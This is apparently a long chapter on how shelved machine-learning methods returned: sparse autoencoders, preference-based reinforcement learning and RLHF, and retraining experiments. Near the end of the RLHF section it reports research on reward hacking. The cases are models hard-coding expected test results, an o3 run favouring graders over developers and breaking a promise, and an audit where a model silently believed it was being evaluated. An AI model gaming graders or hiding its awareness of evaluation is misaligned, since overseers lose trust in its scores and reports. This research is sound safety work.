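AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford released in January 2025, compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two Gemma 2 models. The tasks were to detect whether a text contained a given concept and to steer the model to write about it. The simplest method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. It scored about 0.94 on detection, where 0.5 is chance, while sparse autoencoders scored about 0.7. For steering, asking the model in the prompt worked better than every method that changed its activations. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting scored about 0.9 and sparse autoencoders less than 0.2.

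In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders. The team tested whether probes could recognise harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways that were absent from the training data. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the raw activations with weights fitted to labelled examples, did almost perfectly. Probes that used a few sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar disguises, and retraining the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team had released hundreds of dictionaries for public use the year before, so it had reason to want a better result. It decided to give research on the method lower priority, though it expected to keep using existing dictionaries.

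That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a broader change at Google DeepMind, from reverse-engineering whole models to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said the team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In one of the case studies that influenced the change, a simple difference between activations had been enough.

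The setback resembles that of 2011. In both cases people had credited sparse coding with a success, and careful comparisons then showed that a method that needed much less computation did as well or better on the task. Looking up the 2011 result would not have settled the matter for researchers in 2023, because Coates and Ng had judged dictionaries by classification accuracy and did not test whether a person could understand the elements.

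Doubts also grew about how much sparse autoencoders help people understand models. Heap and colleagues trained them on language models with random weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that, in several settings, the resulting features got interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. A high score therefore need not mean that a feature captures something the model learned. Chanin and colleagues described absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specialised feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for that word already carries the information. An inactive feature is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent.

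### What the defenders reply

Defenders of sparse autoencoders argue that the 2025 tests measured the wrong thing. A supervised probe requires a named concept and labelled examples, and it unsurprisingly performs better when both are available. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without labels, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues largely agree. They advise starting with a probe if the target is known, and using a sparse autoencoder when a reusable vocabulary helps with discovery or with many questions at once.

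Some of the poor steering results also came from choosing the wrong features. Arad and colleagues found in 2025 that features which are active on a concept often do little to make the model write about it. Choosing features by their effect on the output instead improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with supervised methods. But the simple approach still did better in a newer benchmark. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test that steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language, where difference in means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on sparse autoencoder features. The two settings used different layers, so the sparse autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

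A third reply answers the charge that features are unstable and split as dictionaries grow. Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose that a model has a fixed stock of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, features in a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones, and a large dictionary should contain both general features and their special cases. Both predictions held for dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The tests used two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for uses such as search, so they are weaker evidence about models that generate text.

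### Transcoders and attribution graphs

The strongest case for dictionaries may be the transcoder, a variant that describes a calculation instead of a state. It takes the input of a feed-forward layer and learns to predict the layer's output through a sparse list of features. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) extends this idea to attention and replaces the parts of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with transcoders to find the features behind a particular behaviour.

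Anthropic used transcoders in March 2025 to draw attribution graphs, which map how active features influence each other and the next token. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph linked features for Dallas to features for Texas, then Austin, and when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. A probe for "Texas" could have detected the intermediate step but would not have shown how it connected Dallas to Austin. Still, the researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also describe a substitute model whose behaviour can differ from the original's.

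Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders in practice, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them "a valuable tool" for studying behaviour that matters for safety. Researchers look for active features in worrying transcripts, then use those features as probes on other transcripts or as starting points for attribution graphs. The main complaint is that a short transcript can produce thousands or even millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax.

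Der and colleagues therefore averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the dictionary. In one test, Qwen 2.5 7B wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model picked the turn-averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for telling ten turns apart (74% correct, against 95% for the ordinary features), because the ordinary features often record the exact words.

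### A partial reversal, and the return of neurons

Newer tools now offer alternatives to sparse autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in sentences instead of a sparse list, then try to rebuild the activation from the text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they helped find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had moved over the past year from decomposing models into components towards work that could help safety within 18 months.

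A revival can thus be reversed, at least partly. Two of the laboratories that did most to bring sparse coding back had shifted their priorities within about three years, though people still used the method and its literature kept growing. Judged by whether leading groups rely on it, the revival would have looked stronger in 2024 than in 2026.

Some researchers now question the need for a dictionary. Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition, and that most neurons that seem to have unrelated functions began with one concept and expanded into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons, counting their positive and negative sides separately, have one main function, and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood.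 These figures depend on how much weak activity is counted and on what qualifies as a single function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) supports this view by testing whether short descriptions predict a neuron's behaviour. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, all of whom work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

More independent support comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password cracker and one about the Gospels. It adds the token "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or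 less. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts.

The toy case proves that superposition can work, but it doesn't show how much a large model relies on it. If the new estimates hold up, the problem that brought sparse coding back was smaller than researchers believed in 2023, and the study of individual neurons, which they gave up on, will also have been revived.

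## Reinforcement learning from preferences, before and after language models

### From comparisons to scores

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give each one a mark. Reward models turn such choices into scores with a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For items with scores s₁ and s₂, it gives

P(1 over 2) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

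With scores of 1 and 0, the probability that the higher-scored option is preferred is 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. Scores of 11 and 10 give the same probability, because only the difference counts. Chess Elo ratings work the same way on another scale, where a difference of 1 becomes about 174 points.

A program finds the scores by fitting the model to recorded choices. The loss for one choice is −log of the probability that the model gave it. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge prefers the first item and 1.31 if the judge prefers the second. Gradient descent moves the scores apart in proportion to 0.27 if the judge prefers the first item, and closer together in proportion to 0.73 if the judge prefers the second. The less likely choice thus changes the scores nearly three times as much. If the judge prefers the first item 73% of the time, the changes cancel on average.

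In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare stretches of an agent's behaviour. A reward model trained on these comparisons can also score behaviour that nobody has judged, so the agent can practise for thousands of hours without a person watching.

### Small tasks and few judges

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people train a Tetris program by rating its moves as good or bad. Although these were ratings rather than comparisons, the program already learned to predict its trainer's ratings and chose the move with the highest predicted rating. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines, while the other learning programs it was compared with cleared five or fewer. It did not improve further, though, and the best of the others reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. The instructions for Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, mention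 about 10 minutes of practice and 15 of training.

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) used rankings to train a simulated robot to cross a maze. The robot had eight infrared sensors and a neural network of 121 weights. The expert was a program that preferred whichever run came closer to the goal or got there sooner. After each demonstration, it ranked the run against the earlier ones, and the algorithm fitted a score to the rankings. The algorithm then tested variations of the network without the expert and showed it only the most promising one. The robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 without the learned score.

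In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues objected that numerical rewards are often arbitrary. In an earlier simulation of cancer treatment, for example, the reward for the patient's death was −60. They instead compared pairs of actions by simulating what followed each one. This gave them more information from the same simulations, because two actions can differ clearly even when no single action is clearly best. In a pole-balancing task with nine possible actions, 78% of the sampled situations gave at least one usable comparison, but only 27% had a clear best action.

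That same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* also had a program as the judge, but it compared short clips instead of whole runs. Twenty-five comparisons were enough to teach a two-link robot to swing up into a handstand. In another task, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, 50 well-chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 500 random ones.

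Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) report in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that such toy problems usually required 5 to 40 preferences. By contrast, a chess program learned from 2.12 million preferences taken from annotated games, although it described each position with only 15 numbers. A few projects involved real people and machines, including one in which a robot arm learned to hand over a bottle comfortably. But in nearly all the other tests, the experimenters derived the preferences from a numerical reward they already had.

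### Shelved or merely small?

The survey's overview of test problems includes 15 approaches from 2010 to 2016, published in 20 papers. Seven of the 15 share an author with the survey. The overview omits related work such as TAMER, but it gives an idea of how few people were involved.

Arguably, nobody shelved the method, because the field was young and growing. Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a preliminary survey from 2013, wrote that it had "gained significant popularity over the years". Work on agents also continued uninterrupted after large laboratories took an interest. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, including TAMER co-author Stone, extended TAMER to more complex inputs. *B-Pref* (2021) introduced a benchmark for preference-based methods, and Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement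 Learning*, still described growing interest.

But most of the field had never taken up learning from preferences, so it counts as shelved in the sense used here. The famous reinforcement learning results of those years, on Atari games and Go, came from tasks with a built-in score, and no leading system learned its goal from comparisons. Nobody had tried the method on a large problem, so it had not failed a serious test. The case is therefore weak evidence about ideas that a field has examined and rejected. It is better evidence for keeping a few groups working on an idea until the tools it needs exist.

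### Backflips and Atari games

The missing tool was deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to act on complex inputs such as the screen of a video game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues combined it with human comparisons. They wrote that their algorithm took the same basic approach as two of the later papers from Akrour's group, and that they asked for judgements in much the same way as Wilson and colleagues. They also said it might be an instance of what others now call assistance games, in which a machine serves goals that only a person knows.

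The older methods had mostly scored behaviour with a weighted sum of features that a programmer had chosen. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the agent and the reward model, and ran three processes at once:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. A program picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A person prefers one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
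3. The reward model trains on all the judgements so far, and the agent continues with the updated version.

A clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards at each step, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two such scores into a probability. People sometimes slip even when the difference is obvious, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers are random. This changes the 73% in the earlier example to 0.9 × 73% + 5% = 71%. It also keeps every prediction above 5%, so one mistaken answer cannot cause an enormous loss. The researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the judgements and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but choosing pairs this way made results worse on some tasks.

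On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human judgements per task gave nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 judgements each, with mixed results. The agent did better than the standard algorithm at Enduro, a racing game, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. At Q*bert, where short clips are hard to follow, it never got past the first level. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

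After 900 judgements, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do one backflip after another, a behaviour that had no ready-made reward.

In a survey published that December, Wirth and colleagues credited the neural networks with overcoming the problem of scale but objected that they needed many preferences. The 700 preferences were far more than the usual 5 to 40, but a judge took only three to five seconds per pair. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they had collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time. For one Atari game, they estimated that computing cost about $25 and 5,000 judgements cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

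"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also describes an experiment in which people judged only the agent's early behaviour. In Pong, such agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and its predictions became unreliable as the agent began behaving in ways that nobody had judged.

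### A starting point that already works

When training starts, a simulated robot moves at random, so judges have to choose between aimless movements. A language model pretrained to predict a huge amount of text can already write fluently, so judges can compare readable answers from the start, and training only has to make the better kind more common.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied reinforcement learning from preferences to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Judges picked the best of four texts, and the loss extended Bradley-Terry from two items to four. With 5,000 such choices, the model learned to continue stories in a more positive tone, and in 86% of comparisons people preferred its text to the original model's. Summarization went less well, because even after 60,000 choices the model mostly copied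 whole sentences from the article. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and judges in a hurry rewarded that.

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used larger models and supervised their judges more closely. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries were preferred 43% of the time.

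Researchers next extended the method from one task to almost any request. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how they built InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on every pair in each ranking. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

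That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of preference training. The original GPT-3 had never learned to follow instructions, and it often continued a request instead of answering it. Imitating the contractors' answers brought a large improvement, and training on preferences added to it. The result shows that GPT-3 had abilities it rarely used as people wanted, but it is weaker evidence of how much a small model can learn from judgements.

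| Task | Human or simulated judgements |
|---|---|
| Maze robot (Akrour and colleagues) | 39 ranked demonstrations, simulated |
| Two-link robot (Wilson and colleagues) | 25 comparisons, simulated |
| One simulated robot task (Christiano and colleagues) | 700 comparisons, human |
| One Atari game (Christiano and colleagues) | 5,500 comparisons, human |
| Positive tone (Ziegler and colleagues) | 5,000 choices among four texts, human |
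| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | About 65,000 comparisons, human |
| General assistant (Ouyang and colleagues) | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts, human |

Pretraining did not reduce the total number of judgements used, which rose over time, but the scope of the tasks grew much faster. Changing the tone of a model that could already write on any subject took about as many judgements as training an agent to play one Atari game. Preference training also took little computation, with the largest InstructGPT model needing less than 2% of the amount used to pretrain GPT-3.

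Preference learning needed an agent whose first attempts were worth judging. Work outside the field happened to supply one when researchers pretrained language models to predict text. Christiano and several colleagues from the 2017 work also took part in the language experiments, so they already knew the method.

### Keeping the model close to where it started

A reward model is reliable only for text like the text people have judged. To stop the language model from drifting away from it, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

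R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to answer y, π(y) is the probability that the new model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the new model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The best possible model for this reward has a simple form:

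π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the original model gives a good answer 20% of the time and a mediocre one 80% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. With β = 0.5, the weights become 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and 0.8, so the probability of the good answer rises to 65%. Suppose the original model would also write a certain string of gibberish once in a billion times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5. The gibberish has a weight of 10⁻⁹ × e¹⁰, so its probability is still only about 1 in 100,000. With β = 0.1, its weight grows to 10⁻⁹ × e⁵⁰, or about 5 trillion, and the model writes almost nothing else.

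A programming error during OpenAI's 2019 work showed how well the penalty preserves fluent text. The error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty's effect on the reward, so the model kept writing natural English while it optimised for whatever the judges liked least. The judges' instructions were to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and by morning the model was producing only sexually explicit text.

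### Training without a reward model or a human judge

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. They solved the formula for the best model for r:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + constant

The constant is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it disappears from the difference between two scores, much as the sum Z disappears from the gradient in score-based diffusion. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

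L = −log σ(β log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)))

where y₁ is the answer that the judge preferred. In the example with two answers, the probabilities moved from 20% and 80% to 65% and 35%. The formula gives 0.5 × (log 3.24 − log 0.44) = 1, which is the original difference in scores. Training on this loss is ordinary gradient descent on recorded pairs, and the model does not have to generate any text along the way. Meta used DPO for its Llama 3 models in 2024.

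The simplest version learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, as the agents with the endless Pong rallies did, so many developers collect new comparisons between rounds of training. Some early work also skipped the reward model. The slides of *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* group DPO with the 2012 work of Fürnkranz and colleagues because both learn behaviour from preferences without a separate reward. They also treat preference-based reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name in language modelling, as the same thing.

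Developers also replaced many of the human judges with language models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model choose the less harmful of two answers according to written principles, and trained a reward model on its choices. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) gives an example prompt in which the judging model sees a conversation and two possible replies, and has to answer A or B on one principle alone, "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". AI judgements are far cheaper and faster than human ones, but the judging model's mistakes and biases become part of the reward.

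### When a higher score means a worse answer

Stiennon and colleagues had already observed over-optimisation of a reward model. As they trained harder against an early one, its scores for the summaries kept rising, while people's opinion of them improved at first and then fell.

Measuring it properly would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, trained language models on the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. For reinforcement learning, the true score roughly followed

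R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b are fitted constants. The score rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing, so there is a limit to how few judgements suffice.

In these experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the best trade-off between true score and distance. It only made training stop earlier along the same curve. The penalty can therefore prevent a severe failure like the one in the gibberish example, but it does not make the reward model more accurate about ordinary answers.

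For mathematics and programming, developers replaced the learned reward model with a program that compares a final answer with the known one or runs code against tests. These verifiable rewards became central to training reasoning models. DeepSeek used them for R1-Zero in January 2025, and avoided neural reward models for that model because it had found that large-scale reinforcement learning could exploit them. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Developers still use preferences where no program can check the answer, for example on tone or helpfulness, and DeepSeek brought reward models back for such qualities in the final training of R1.

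Models can also exploit a grader that is a program. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that contains the expected test results instead of computing them. A more general worry is that training teaches a model to pursue whatever the grader rewards. Good behaviour is poor evidence against this, because such a model acts just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, as Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out.

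Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to distinguish following the grader from following the developer. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and papers in which graders reward Python code that uses list comprehensions, while the developer prefers for-loops. They trained a second copy on material with these preferences swapped. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses list comprehensions than the second. If the first uses them 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap.

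They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. Gaps for other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone. In an honesty test, the model had to promise not to use a tool that it then needed to finish its task. What the documents had taught the model about the grader strongly affected whether the late version kept its promise, but had little effect on the early version.

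The measure also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies were known. After Redwood Research trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its rewards, the gap on the comprehension test was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Even the smaller gap is notable, because nobody had trained that version to cheat. Højmark and colleagues studied only one o3 run, without its safety training, so their results do not establish how strongly released models favour the grader. The invented documents also gave the models unusually clear information about what graders reward, which they may not have in ordinary use.

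## Experiments that separate hardware, data and better training

### Two explanations and what they predict

In each of the five histories, several conditions changed at once. Two well-known essays offer general explanations of which change matters most.

Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, and that a good idea can look like a failure because it doesn't suit them. For example, a Google system that learned to recognise cats in 2012 ran on 16,000 CPU cores. A year later, researchers reported doing the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

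Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded instead from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge of the task, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He argued that researchers tend to miss this because they plan as if their computing budget were fixed, which is nearly true within a single project.

A simple formula, which neither essay uses, shows how the predictions differ. Suppose a method's error is A(eC)^(−a), where C is the computing budget, e is the share of the chip's speed that the method can use, a is how fast the method improves with computation, and A is a constant. If Sutton is right, a shelved method returns once budgets are big enough, but only if its a is larger than its rival's. If Hooker is right, a method returns when a new chip or software library raises its e, even if budgets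 stay the same.

The two effects can also combine. Suppose an established method has error 4C^(−0.1) and a shelved one has error 8C^(−0.2). The shelved method has the higher error until C = 1,024 and the lower error beyond it. If it can use only a tenth of the chip's speed, its error becomes 8(C/10)^(−0.2), and it needs a budget 100 times larger, C = 102,400, to match the established method.

Current hardware handicaps some techniques. Capsule networks, an experimental design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. In 2023 Mince and colleagues, including Hooker, tested how well the main machine learning software libraries work when moved to other kinds of chip. A library could lose more than 40% of its key functions, and some of those that still worked became too slow to be useful. These findings show that unusual ideas can be hard to try,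 but not that capsule networks would outperform other methods on a chip designed for them.

### Old vision models with new training

A third possibility is that an old method was sound but people trained it badly. Researchers can test this directly by retraining it.

In 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a network with about 9,760 parameters to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training took three days on a workstation. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022 and trained it in about 90 seconds on a laptop. The original data seem to be lost, so he used shrunken digits from a later collection. His version misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

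Karpathy then kept the network size and the 7,291 training digits the same but changed the training recipe. A modern loss function and a newer form of gradient descent reduced the number of mistakes to 72. Creating extra examples by shifting the training images by up to a pixel reduced it to 43, and dropout with a simpler non-linear function reduced it to 32. Karpathy also tried the old and new recipes with about seven times as many digits.

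| Training recipe | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 82 mistakes | 54 mistakes |
| Modern | 32 mistakes | 24 mistakes |

On the 1989 workstation, the modern recipe would have taken almost 12 days instead of three. A group that knew the recipe could have made most of this improvement without a better computer. Finding the recipe would have been much harder, because Karpathy could try an idea in minutes, while LeCun's group would have needed days. Faster hardware can therefore help a method indirectly, by letting people learn how to train it.

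Wightman, Touvron and Jégou ran a similar test in *ResNet strikes back* (2021) on ResNet-50, a 2015 image-recognition network that many researchers still used as a baseline. They kept its design and used no extra images, but changed the loss, the optimisation method and the way they distorted the training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from the usual 76.1% to 80.4%. Their best recipe made 600 passes through the images instead of 90, but longer training explains only part of the gain, since a recipe with 100 passes and smaller training images still reached 78.1%.

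Retraining ResNet-50 also makes the progress of newer designs look smaller. EfficientNet-B4, a later network, had a published accuracy of 82.9%. That was 6.8 points above ResNet-50's older figure but only 2.5 points above its retrained one, and EfficientNet-B4 had the advantage of larger images.

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) changed the network's design as well as its training. They started with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. Transformers had begun to replace such networks. They first trained ResNet-50 with a transformer's recipe, including 300 passes through the training data, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then copied design choices from Swin, a leading vision transformer, while keeping the amount of computation roughly the same. The changes included larger filters and fewer non-linear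 functions, but not attention. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for a Swin model of similar size.

Researchers had already studied all of these changes in convolutional networks, according to Liu and colleagues, but had not combined them. ConvNeXt also kept a small lead over Swin, 87.5% to 87.3%, when both were larger and trained on more images. Attention was therefore not the reason for Swin's advantage at these sizes. The redesign's 3.2-point gain may be an overestimate, however. Wightman and colleagues used a training recipe tuned for ResNet-50 and reached 79.8% in 300 passes without changing the network, a point above the baseline that Liu and colleagues started from.

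### Better data or better models

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han made a similar comparison for language models. They combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. At the largest budget, the newest text collection reduced the computation needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest model recipe by a factor of 3.7.

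The training recipe mattered more than the extra data in Karpathy's test but less in Patel and Han's, so the balance depends on the task and on what "better data" means. Karpathy added more digits of the same kind, whereas much of the gain in text came from better selection of web pages. The gains from data and recipe also overlap, since Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, while multiplying the separate factors would give 44 times over the same period.

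They tuned little besides the learning rate (the step size in gradient descent), and their benchmarks were fairly easy. They also suspect that the main value of the newer model recipes was making much larger training runs possible, which experiments with small models cannot measure.

### Gains that grow with scale

By an earlier estimate, training a language model to the same quality took 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain on small models by changing one component at a time. All the changes they tested, including the move from an LSTM to a transformer, together reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

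Most of the remaining gain seems to depend on scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to 2023 computing budgets, where replacing the LSTM with an early transformer reduces the computation needed by a factor of 352. They reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

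Sutton's explanation predicts a gap that widens with computation. The result also suggests that parallel training was not the transformer's only advantage. Gundlach and colleagues measured computation in arithmetic operations instead of hours, so the LSTM was not penalized for training slowly, but it still fell behind.

The figure of 352 is very uncertain because no model in these experiments had more than 30 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the method extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude in computation. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that a more thorough search for settings might improve the LSTM. Their results do not cover the newer recurrent layers in today's hybrids, which differ greatly from the LSTM they tested.

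*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation, that algorithms favour large scale because researchers were scaling up and developed algorithms for that purpose. It illustrates dependence on scale with an extreme case, capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. If T is 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. If T is 1,000, the same improvement raises capability from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Such a method would look useless in a small test, even a fair one. If researchers did develop algorithms for large scale, they may also have overlooked methods that work well with little computation.

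### How a fair-looking test can mislead

Small experiments can also rank methods wrongly because of poor tuning. New methods often have an advantage because their inventors tune them carefully, then compare them with an old method's published score. Using the same training recipe for both does not solve the problem. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, using a recipe they had tuned for each. The network the recipe was tuned for won each time, ResNet-50 by 79.9% to 79.6% and DeiT-S by 80.4% to 79.2%. The fairest comparison is between each network's best result, which favours DeiT-S by half a percentage point.

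Small models make this problem worse. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with many randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings gave a loss close to the best one, and at 134 million parameters 28.1% did. Someone who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model (1 − 0.921⁴) and a 73% chance for the larger one. With four settings per size, the small models showed no scaling law. A clear but imprecise one appeared with 64 settings, and an accurate one with 256.

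Lourie and colleagues then revisited an old dispute over where to place normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a transformer within a steady range. The original 2017 design normalised each block's output, and researchers took nearly three years to settle on normalising the input instead. Lourie's team reached the same conclusion using models of up to 134 million parameters, trying at least 128 settings for each combination of design and size. The experiment used about as much computation as training a 1-billion-parameter model five times.

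This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test a shelved method cheaply, although the researchers already knew which answer the field had reached. Their result was also less clear beyond the sizes they tested. The 2017 design eventually overtook its rival when they fitted each design's curve separately, but not when they assumed that both designs approach the same lowest possible loss. Good tuning makes the ranking at a given size more reliable, but it cannot rule out a later reversal like that of the Mamba-2 hybrid in the Olmo experiments.

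A poor result in one small trial is weak evidence against a shelved method, unless the researchers thoroughly tuned both that method and its competitor at several model sizes. Supporters of the shelved method still need positive evidence, such as a disadvantage that shrinks steadily as the models grow.

### What enabled each of the five revivals

The table applies these distinctions to the five cases. "Tested" means researchers varied the condition, or something close to it, and measured the effect. "Plausible" means the explanation fits the timing or the engineering, but nobody has tested it in isolation.

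The evidence is strongest for training techniques. Researchers have also measured how some of the methods improve with more computation, which bears on Sutton's explanation. Hooker's explanation is harder to test, because a test would require running the same method on different kinds of chip with equally good software for each. None of the five histories includes such an experiment.

| Method | Hardware | Data | Training technique | Strong base model | New use |
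|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of experts | Tested: the advantage grew with the computing budget. Plausible: whole experts suited GPU clusters | Tested: the largest models needed more text | Tested: balancing the experts lowered perplexity | No clear role | Plausible: very large models at a limited running cost |
| Recurrent and state-space models | Plausible: new layers suited GPUs better | No clear role | Tested: gates that ignore the previous memory made training much faster | No clear role | Plausible: agents that process very long texts |
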